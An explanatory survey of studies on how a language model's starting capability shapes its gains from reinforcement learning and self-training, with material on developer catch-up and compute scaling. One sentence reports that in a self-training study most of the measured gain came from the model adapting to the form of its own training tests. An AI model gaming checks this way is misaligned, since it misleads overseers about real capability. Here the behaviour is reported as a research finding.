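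A near-zero correlation between starting and final scores means that the models that started lower caught up almost completely, so the starting score was still related to the gain. The model with correct solutions gained 17 points from RL, while the model from the worst version gained at least 58. A regression of gain on starting score would have a slope close to −1.

The results probably differ from those of the chess experiment because the models were made to differ in another way. Misra and colleagues started all 361 models from the same base model, and brief SFT on bad examples may have disturbed its answers without destroying what it had learned in pretraining. They also continued RL until scores levelled off, by which time any differences in how fast the models improved could have disappeared. In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues varied the pretraining and mostly stopped RL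 well before scores reached their ceiling. A lead from pretraining can therefore persist through RL even if a lead from SFT does not.

The SFT stage still mattered in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, although the model's score after SFT did not show this. Without SFT, the model reached only 35.0% after RL. When it was first trained on eight very short examples with wrong sums, it reached 69.3%, well above the 60.7% it reached when SFT used the full set of correct solutions. Because their sums were wrong, the eight examples could only have taught the model how to lay out an answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that the form of an answer comes from SFT and the reasoning from RL. They tested one small model on one set of school problems, and the base model could already solve about a fifth of the test, so the conclusion may not hold for harder subjects that require new knowledge.

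Measuring the base model's pass@k before any SFT avoids the distortions that SFT introduces. In *RL Excursions*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both school and competition mathematics. This helps developers choose a checkpoint, but it again relates the level before RL to the level after, not to the gain. The study also did not compare pass@k with the SFT score, so the evidence for preferring pass@k comes mainly from Kang and colleagues.

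### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In all of these studies, models with different scores also differ in other ways. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, came closer to changing only the starting level. They measured how often several models produced a particular line from a film, then fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the line more likely and another to make it less likely. Then they applied RL with a reward for producing the exact line. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained it.

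| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Raised, before RL | Raised, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

For the two smallest models, the copy that started higher gained much more. Qwen2-1.5B gained less than half a percentage point when it started at 0.31% and about 85 points when it started at 7.96%. The difference is also large in log-odds, where the gains were 0.8 and 5.0. Both copies of Qwen2-7B reached almost 100%, so the one that started lower gained more. As on the S-shaped curves in the chess experiment, a better start brings a larger gain when scores are low and a smaller gain when they are near the ceiling.

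The effect of the starting probability also depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one problem from a mathematics competition, which an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%). RL raised this to 10.2% when only the correct final answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when a second model also gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate steps. The copy with a raised starting probability began at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward. Its final success rate was therefore about 76 points higher than the unmodified model's under the simple reward, but no higher with partial credit.

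Partial credit works because a model that never reaches the answer can still get closer on some attempts than on others. But Clay and colleagues wrote the five steps for a single problem, then trained and tested the model on that same problem. Developers rarely have such precise guidance for thousands of problems. The experiment shows that low starting capability need not limit the gain from training if the reward is informative enough, but it doesn't show how often developers can provide such a reward.

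### Predicting which problems a model will learn

A model can solve some problems far more often than its average score suggests, and others far less often. Many developers choose training problems by how often the model already solves them, assuming it will gain most on those within reach. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested this assumption with 18 further-trained versions of two small base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Various groups trained most of these versions, each with its own data and methods.

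Duan studied competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. The gain on each problem is the success rate after further training minus the base model's rate. A weak correlation between a measure and these gains could mean that the measure is a poor predictor or that the gains are largely random. To distinguish the two, Duan calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach.

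The calculation starts by splitting the trained versions into two halves and correlating the average gains on each problem. If that correlation is r, then:

R = 2r / (1 + r), and noise ceiling = √R

R is the reliability of the average over all the versions. It is higher than r, the correlation between the two halves, because the full average uses twice as many versions as each half. If r is 0.68, R is 0.81 and the ceiling, √R, is 0.90. A predictor with a correlation of ρ explains a share ρ²/R of the predictable variation.

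The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so when different groups trained the same base model, it tended to improve on the same problems. The gains of the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so these were not simply the easier problems. A model's gains from further training seem to depend on what that particular model can almost do. The gains from any single training run were still hard to predict, because well over half of their variation was specific to that run.

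The base model's own success rate only weakly predicted its gains from training, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. One reason may be that Duan included only problems with starting rates between zero and 10%, so the rates varied little. The success rate of a larger model from the same family was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. Even so, the best predictor or combination of predictors available before training explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other.

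The same measures explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final success rates. A problem's starting level predicts its later level much better than it predicts the gain, because the later level includes the starting level. Reporting only final scores can therefore make the starting level look about twice as informative about the effect of training as it is.

The best predictor of a new run's gains was the gains of an existing run from another group. The correlation between the two averaged 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance measures combined. Part of this advantage was an artefact, because both gains were calculated by subtracting the same noisy estimate of the base model's success rate, so errors in that estimate shifted both gains in the same direction. When Duan estimated the base model's success rate from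 a separate sample for each gain, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. They were still higher than those of the base-model measures (0.28 and 0.16) and the larger model's success rate (0.28 and 0.21). This method cannot be used for a base model that nobody has yet trained further.

### Whether RL only sharpens what the base model has

How much a model's starting capability limits its later gains depends partly on what RL does. If RL only makes a base model choose more reliably among solutions it can already find, the base model's capability limits what RL can achieve. If RL can also produce new solutions, a model that starts out weaker has more room to catch up.

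Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, traces the first view, often called sharpening, to 2025 work by Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after RL. The RL models did much better with one attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had many. This suggests that the base model could already solve those problems and that RL only made the solutions more frequent. Zhao and colleagues, whom Qu also cites, varied the pretraining data and found that RL amplified whichever patterns the data had established.

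The simplest form of sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses between one correct and one wrong move, and the power is 2. If the correct move starts at 60%, it rises to 69%. If it starts at 10%, it falls to about 1%, and the chance of finding it within 16 attempts drops from 81% to 18%. Over many puzzles, sharpening can therefore increase success at the first attempt while reducing the number of puzzles the model solves within 16 attempts.

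Shen and colleagues tested this description on their chess models and found that it fitted only moderately well. RL sharpened the models on average, but by very different amounts from one position to another. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. Because these effects partly cancel, success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat during RL for the larger models and occasionally fell. Success at the first attempt still rose. More pretraining was often the better way to increase success within 16 attempts.

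Shen and colleagues count the promotion of unlikely moves as discovery, but their threshold for "unlikely" is loose. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model could already find many of these moves, so promoting them is also consistent with the sharpening view.

Experiments with random rewards also support sharpening. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to its answers, and its mathematics scores improved. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had. The same training cut an OLMo 3 model's score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. They attribute the difference to the base models, since Qwen2.5-Math was already strongly inclined towards correct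 mathematical reasoning.

The clearest evidence against pure sharpening comes from tasks in which researchers control what the model has learned. Qu reports that Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, separately and never showed it the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine them, and it transferred the skill to new settings. Clay and colleagues' result with partial credit also counts against pure sharpening, because some of the model's new solutions joined steps that it had previously managed only in separate attempts. But the unmodified model already solved the problem occasionally, so this was not a wholly new ability.

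*RL Excursions* suggests that the order of training explains part of the disagreement. When RL followed SFT, success at the first attempt rose and success within 32 attempts fell slightly, as the sharpening view predicts. Applying RL directly to the base model raised both. The researchers suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so it had little left to discover during RL. Some of the improvement from direct RL may be in formatting, because the base models needed eight worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right form, whereas RL included a reward for correct formatting.

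Pass@k is also an imperfect test of whether a model has an ability. With enough attempts, a model can guess a short numerical answer without valid reasoning, which makes the base model look more capable than it is. But even if a model fails all 1,000 attempts, its chance of success may not be zero. The conclusions on both sides of the dispute therefore depend on how many attempts count as enough.

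Qu argues that the answer depends on whether the base model can produce a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each necessary step when someone sets the steps out for it. A model that can do both needs only sharpening. A model that can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution has to learn to combine them, and a model that can't perform some of the steps probably needs more pretraining or SFT first.

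On this account, RL can improve two models by very different amounts even if both start with scores close to zero, and the difference would not be predictable from their scores or pass@k. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models performed every step reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward.

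## Starting points too low for training to work

Qu's results suggest that further training has no effect on models that start below a certain level. A straight line fitted to many models would not show this threshold.

In growth theory, such a threshold creates a poverty trap. Azariadis and Drazen (1990), in *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, used this idea to try to explain why countries with similar technology can follow different growth paths, contrary to standard models. In their model, society's return on education rises with the amount of education people already have. A country that starts with little education gains little from adding more and stays poor, while an otherwise identical country that starts with more can grow rich. Ciccone and Matsuyama (1993), in *Start-Up Costs and Pecuniary Externalities as Barriers to Economic Development*, described a similar trap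 for an economy with few specialised inputs, such as machine parts. Its producers rely on labour instead, so firms have little reason to pay the start-up costs of supplying new inputs.

RL is similarly circular. It improves a model by reinforcing its successes, so it has almost nothing to reinforce when the model almost never succeeds.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using puzzles where they could set how often a model tried the right action before RL. In each puzzle, the model must remove an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools. The usual tool, a key in the case of the chest, works 80% of the time. In 5% of puzzles the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, a hammer, always does. A failed key produces the same message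 whether or not the lock has changed.

Each failure makes it more likely that the lock has changed:

chance of a changed lock after k failures = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The chance is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if this chance is above 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 9 million games they had generated. They made the switch rarer by adding games from a stubborn player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. The rate of switching after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000 in the training games, and the models learned to switch at about the same rate as in the games they were trained on.

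RL then scored each attempt 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. As in the studies described earlier, it grouped attempts at the same puzzle and reinforced those that scored above their group's average. If one of four attempts wins, the average is 0.25, so the winner is 0.75 above it and each loser is 0.25 below. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the model does not change. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins.

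Meanwhile, training on groups in which the key wins makes the key more likely. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 RL runs learned it. RL also cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, so these models ended further from the right behaviour than they started.

### Runs that learn everything or nothing

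The puzzle world had nine rules like the chest rule, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch under none of the rules, 53 learned to under all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count a run as taking off if it learns more than half of the rules. At the most frequent level, 1 in 23, 21 of 30 runs took off, compared with 10 of 30 at about 1 in 115.

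Runs that took off had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suspect that all the rules depend on one shared mechanism inside the model, but they did not look for it.

Near the threshold, one run could improve a lot while another with the same settings barely improved. The average gain over many runs therefore rises gradually with the starting probability, even though hardly any single run has a moderate gain. A developer who tried only one run at each starting level could easily conclude that a small difference at the start was decisive, or that a large one did not matter.

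### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds of take-off before training from the number of groups expected to contain a success with the new action. If each attempt has the same chance p of such a success, and each group has N attempts, then:

expected successful groups = number of groups × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N attempts fail, so the bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. The standard budget in the experiments was 102,400 attempts, or 6,400 groups of 16. If p is 1 in 1,000, each group has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so about 102 groups are expected to contain one. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls to about 10.

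They fitted a curve to 400 runs, where D is the expected number of successful groups:

chance of take-off = 1 − exp[−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D)]

The chance of take-off is 10% with about 10 successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. In the example, the model with p at 1 in 1,000 has a 97% chance of take-off, and the model with p at 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance. Both models would most likely score zero if they tried each of 100 such problems once, so an ordinary benchmark can miss a difference that determines whether a model gains anything from training.

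The number of groups containing a success also explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. A second success in a group adds little, because the first already moves the model in the right direction. Suppose the model wins with the hammer in 2% of attempts at puzzles with a changed lock, which make up 1 puzzle in 20. With 25,600 groups of 4, about 1,280 groups face a changed lock, and about 99 of them contain a success. With 400 groups of 256, only about 20 groups face a changed lock, so at most about 20 can contain a success. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 went through the same 400 puzzles eight times, all 10 took off.

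### How a larger budget moves the threshold

None of the runs with the switch in 1 of 232 decisions took off on the standard budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 new runs four or eight times that budget, and 15 took off, compared with the 15.1 predicted by the curve. The 400 runs used to fit the curve appear to include these 20, so the close match is not an independent test. The 15 successes still show that a larger budget can overcome the earlier failures.

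When p is small, the expected number of successful groups is close to the total number of attempts multiplied by p. A model with a tenth of the starting probability therefore needs about ten times the budget for the same odds. For a switch ten times rarer still, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that half of the runs would take off with about 40 times the standard budget. A low starting probability thus increases the budget needed for a gain but does not rule it out, unlike a poverty trap, where waiting longer does not help. The required budget can still be too large in practice, and if p is exactly zero, no budget is enough.

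The count also treats p as fixed, although p changes during training. In one set of runs, the researchers kept the number of groups the same but used fewer puzzles and repeated them more often. The curve predicted that about 6 of 10 runs would take off in every case. That was correct when the model saw each puzzle once, but all 10 took off when it saw each puzzle 32 or 64 times. After 100 training steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on puzzles the model had seen eight times.

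Some of this progress happens before a run's score takes off. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 base models. When the same training budget was split into eight short runs, each starting again from the base model, at least one took off for only 3 of the 10. A flat score early in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has started too low.

The figure of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle world and training method. Across 910 runs with 13 different settings, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct puzzles, but a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many groups. Model size made no detectable difference, although the largest model had only 85 million parameters. The games used a vocabulary of 108 words and tested a single kind of decision. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also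 tried a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. It won only 60% of games with unchanged locks, mostly because it gave invalid moves, so they could not run RL on it.

The film-line experiment by Clay and colleagues, which used ordinary language models, fits the same broad pattern. Their result with partial credit also suggests a remedy that takes fewer resources than increasing the budget, because the model can still learn from a group of failed attempts if some score higher than others.

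### Models that judge their own answers

In the puzzle world, a program decides which attempts succeed. Many tasks have no such program. For these, researchers have tried letting models judge their own answers and training them on the ones they approve. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement broadly, as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision. This definition allows outside programs or other models to check the answers. Without outside help, a model's gain also depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones at the start.

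Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model approves − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and approves 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it approves 40 correct and 20 wrong ones, so its approved answers are 67% accurate. The gap between that and its overall accuracy is 17 points, and training on the approved answers could raise its accuracy by about that much. A model that approves correct and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, however accurate it is.

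Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement and here is 17 out of 50 points, or about a third. They measured both gaps in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems. When models explained their judgement and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a different rate in each family.

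Part of the rise in the relative gap may be arithmetic. If a model with 90% accuracy judges exactly as well as the model in the example, its approved answers are about 95% accurate. Its gap is about 5 points and its relative gap is 47%, compared with 33% for the weaker model, yet both improve by 0.69 in log-odds. A growing relative gap therefore does not show by itself that larger models are better judges. It may still understate how much their judgement improves, because better models make subtler mistakes. Song and colleagues found that, with the judge held constant, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers became more capable.

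Several small models, including Llama 2 7B and two 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, had no positive gap with nearly every method of judging. However, one of those Qwen models had a gap of 3.4 points when Song and colleagues ranked its answers by the probability it gave to the label "Correct" and used the best cut-off. The floor therefore depends on how researchers ask for the judgement.

The gap also depends on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, it was about zero for the Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the answers it approved were correct. On factual questions, the gap was below 1 point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. A model that can't answer a factual question usually can't check an answer to it either, so a high starting score brought no gain.

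Repeated rounds of self-training soon stopped helping. In Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Higher starting compute predicted a larger relative gap in the first round, but larger models did not keep improving for noticeably longer.

### Equations for the starting gap and the final gain

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into equations. They measured the model's uncertainty about its answers, which is higher when it gives those answers a lower probability. S is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and V is the uncertainty of the best answer the model can select from several attempts. The gap G is S − V. Their equations are:

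dS/dt = −α × (kG − b)

dV/dt = −β × (kG − b)

The gap drives both improvements, and α is larger than β, so the model's ordinary answers catch up with its selected ones. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where improvement stops. The total improvement in ordinary answers is:

total gain = α/(α − β) × (starting gap − b/k)

If α is twice β and b/k is 0.1, a model with a starting gap of 0.5 gains 0.8 in total, and a model with a starting gap of 0.3 gains 0.4. The model with the larger gap also improves faster at first, but both take the same time to complete half of their gain. A model gains nothing if its starting gap is b/k or smaller.

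The equations also imply, implausibly, that a model with worse ordinary answers can end up better because it started with a larger gap. If two models both start with a V of 1.0, but S is 1.5 for one and 1.3 for the other, then with the values above the first improves to 0.7 and the second only to 0.9.

This result assumes that α, β and b/k are the same for both models, but experiments by Sun and colleagues cast doubt on that. They compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. The least trained version had the largest gap and improved fastest, and the fully trained one improved slowest. But the fitted value of α also fell, from 146 to 16, so the versions differed in more than their starting gap.

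For Phi-4-mini, another small model, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds of training. Many processes that slow down over time would fit such a curve, so the good fit is weak support for the particular equations. A model's uncertainty can also fall because it grows more confident in wrong answers. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on a set of mathematics problems, but it had trained on those problems.

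### Whether small models can improve themselves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how starting capability affects training on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. Training then made the model more likely to produce the solutions it had judged correct than those it had judged wrong. In a second version, the model also revised its solutions in response to its own feedback. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same models with correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

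| Parameters | Before training | Own judgements | Own feedback and revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The smallest model barely gained from its own judgements. Its score of 8.4% was the best of four results with different cut-offs for accepting a judgement, and the other three were below its starting score. It often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most, and the largest gained less in every column, so gains did not rise steadily with starting scores.

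The smallest model failed more because it judged poorly than because it could not learn. With correct labels, it gained 0.52 in log-odds, not far below the 4-billion-parameter model's 0.66. When each model used its own judgements, the smallest gained 0.08 and the larger one 0.42.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its judgements are reliable enough to help. But none of the Gemma models they trained on the puzzles started between 7.8% and 31.0%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. A Qwen2.5 model started at 18.1% and ended at 17.6%, but it had trained on other problems. Qi and colleagues also cite studies in which models with 1.5 billion or 3 billion parameters improved themselves, and think the result may depend heavily on the subject or the model family.

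*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) likewise found no sharp cutoff in model size below which training stopped working on tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing fiction. The models learned from their own comparisons between pairs of responses. Larger models gained more, but even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its base model in 54.6% of comparisons after training, where 50% would mean no improvement. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its base model in 75.2%.

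Small models may gain little from hints they write themselves, even when they are given the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, asked them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then had them retry the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%, and longer hints tended to help less. Since the models retried only questions they had got wrong, their accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may be luck. The experiment did not retrain the models or include large ones, so it shows a weakness in small models but does not locate a threshold.

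Weak judgement and weak problem-solving also tend to occur together. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models judged another model's responses less accurately on requests where they could not improve a flawed response themselves. A model may therefore be least able to check its own work on the problems where it most needs to improve.

A starting point that is too low for self-training can still be high enough for distillation from a teacher model. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training improved its performance on no more than two of them, while distillation improved it on 8 to 11.

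A program that checks answers can also be enough. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model initially answered none of 889 exam questions correctly. It then trained on tasks it had written itself, while an interpreter, a program that runs code, determined the correct answers. Across three repetitions of the experiment, the model answered between 59 and 83 questions correctly after three rounds. Writing its own tasks may have let the model start with easier ones, giving it successes to learn from despite its score of zero on the exam. The researchers first judged two other versions of the experiment by the training loop's own tests. Most of the measured gain in those versions came from adapting to the form of the tests and did not transfer to a neutral wording.

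### A proposed introspection threshold

A more speculative threshold concerns systems that improve their own ability to improve. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine below some level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build equally or more complex ones. Starting from this idea, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that sustained self-improvement similarly requires introspection, meaning the ability of a system to obtain an adequate description of its own workings, simulate itself and use the results to choose changes.

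They prove that programs with this ability can exist, but they present the threshold for language models as a hypothesis. Their review found only partial forms of introspection in current models. They know of no single number that measures how close a model is to the threshold, so researchers cannot yet test whether models that start closer to it later gain more.

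## Whether developers that start behind catch up

A developer with a weak model can copy published methods, raise money or start again from a better base model, options that a training run with no successes to learn from doesn't have. Leaderboard data show some catch-up, but not that developers that start behind are on course to draw level. The theory's predictions are opposite depending on the scale.

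### Gains from one flagship model to the next

Raman and colleagues followed developers on the LM Arena leaderboard from March 2024 to September 2026. Each time a developer's highest-rated model changed, they compared the new model with the old one in eight categories, such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. Their regression is:

gain = developer-category constant + category-quarter constant + β × gap + error

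The gap is how far the old model's rating was below the best rival's in that category just before the change. Twelve developers had enough releases to be included. They changed flagship models 106 times, which gives 848 observations across eight categories. The estimate of β is 0.48 (standard error 0.117), so a gap 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement. Measuring the gap to the second-best rival or to the average of the top three gave similar slopes (0.485 and 0.521), and the slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

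Regression to the mean could produce such a slope, because an old model's rating that is too low by chance inflates both the gap and the gain. Raman and colleagues corrected for this with the sampling variance that LM Arena reports for each rating, and the slope fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. The change could be small even if the ratings were noisy, because noise in the gap also flattens the slope, and the two errors almost cancel if the true slope is near one half and the two ratings are equally noisy.

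In a separate test, Raman and colleagues directly measured the false slope that noise alone produces. They split 116,257 votes at random into two halves, rated every model on each half, and treated the second rating as if it belonged to a newer model. No model had changed, but the slope still averaged 0.099 over 20 splits, about a fifth of the main estimate. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The votes covered only April to July 2025 and three of the eight categories.

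Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers were responding to strong rivals or recovering from their own weaknesses. They regressed the new model's rating on the old model's rating and the best rival's rating separately. A 10-point weakness in the old model shrank to 3.6 points in the new one. A rival that was 10 points stronger predicted a new model 0.8 points weaker, with a standard error of 1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result therefore comes from the developer's own weakness, which fits the idea that weak categories are easier to improve. It doesn't support the idea that developers improve most where a rival is unusually strong.

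### What the slope of 0.48 leaves open

The regression gives each developer its own constant in each category, so it compares a gap with that developer's usual gap in the same category. About half of any gap beyond the usual one disappears by the next release, but the usual gap can last indefinitely. For example, a leader might gain 48 points between releases while a lagging developer gains 24 points plus 0.48 times its gap. A developer 100 points behind would then gain 72 points and narrow the gap to 76, but one 50 points behind would gain 48, the same as the leader, and remain 50 behind. In the theory Raman and colleagues propose, gaps vanish because diminishing returns eventually bring the leader's progress close to zero.

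The ratings contain signs of such lasting differences. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's rating in each category with the rating predicted from the developer's overall strength and the category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the rating was either above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was persistently strong in creative writing.

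Adding a constant for each release, which limits the comparison to categories within a single release, raised the slope to 0.949. So if a model was unusually weak for its developer in one category, the developer's next model was almost back to normal in that category. This result concerns a developer's relative strengths across categories, and a developer could return to its usual pattern while falling further behind overall.

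Nickell bias may also remain. The developers averaged about nine releases each, and by the approximation given earlier, a true slope of 0.26 would then be estimated as 0.48. The slope was higher for releases in 2026 (0.849) than in 2025 (0.455), but a single year includes even fewer releases per developer, so this is weak evidence that catch-up has sped up.

The sample also favours successful developers and releases. Raman and colleagues required at least four changes of flagship, and only 12 of the 59 organisations on the leaderboard qualified. A new model normally became the flagship only if voters rated it above the old one, so disappointing releases are mostly missing. The ratings measure which answers voters prefer, and these may not be the correct ones.

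### A more crowded frontier

The leader's advantage in ratings has also shrunk. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding near the top does not come only from the same few companies releasing more models.

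However, new entrants can narrow the gap between the top-ranked model and the 10th without any developer catching up. If 100 models are spread evenly over 400 rating points, the 10th is about 36 points below the first. If another 100 models join over the same range, the gap falls to about 18 points, although no existing developer has gained on the leader. Developers joined the leaderboard during 2025 and 2026, so new entrants probably explain part of the narrowing. A stricter test would follow only the developers present in July 2024, including any that later dropped out.

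Users have also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is 1 divided by the sum of squared market shares, so two developers with equal shares count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as 1.2. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens. With a 150-point gap, voters still prefer the leader's answer about 70% of the time, so a developer can attract many users without matching the leader.

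### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget never grows will approach the performance of the leaders. They compare a "meek" developer, which spends a fixed sum on each training run, with a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If loss follows a power law in compute, the gap between them after t years is:

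gap in loss = R₀ × [(g_h × g_a)^(−αt) − (g_h × g_a × g_i)^(−αt)]

R₀ is the reducible loss at the start, which is the same for both developers. The yearly growth factors are 1.4 for hardware (g_h), 2.8 for algorithms (g_a) and 3.57 for the frontier developer's investment (g_i). The meek developer gains only from hardware and algorithms, so its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows 3.9-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

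Gundlach and colleagues use an exponent α of 0.155 and a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. These values make R₀ about 0.85, and the table is calculated from them. The lag is the time since the frontier developer reached the meek developer's current loss.

| Years | Frontier's lead in compute | Reducible loss, meek | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap in loss | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
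| 0 | 1× | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 46× | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 580× | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^11× | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 9.6 |

The gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer's lead in compute keeps growing. The timing depends heavily on the exponent relating loss to compute. With the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the gap peaks after about nine years.

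Whether the meek developer appears to catch up after the peak depends on the measure. It reduces its loss by more each year than the frontier developer does, because the frontier developer has so little reducible loss left. But it never gains in proportional terms, since it removes 19% of its reducible loss each year and the frontier developer removes 34%. Its lag also grows by almost half a year every year.

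The two developers start at the same level in this example, so it does not test the effect of starting behind. It shows that a developer's advantage in loss can shrink even as its advantage in inputs grows.

Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up faster than those who train them. They estimate that the effective size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year. Under their scaling assumptions, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training compute. Users catch up completely once their budget covers running the best model available. However, they may be renting the leader's own model, so their access to its capabilities doesn't mean that another developer has caught up.

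On MMLU-Pro, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged rapidly on the best models at any price. But with parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap for small models looked constant or growing. The evidence is inconclusive, partly because newer small models may owe their performance to distillation or unusually long training.

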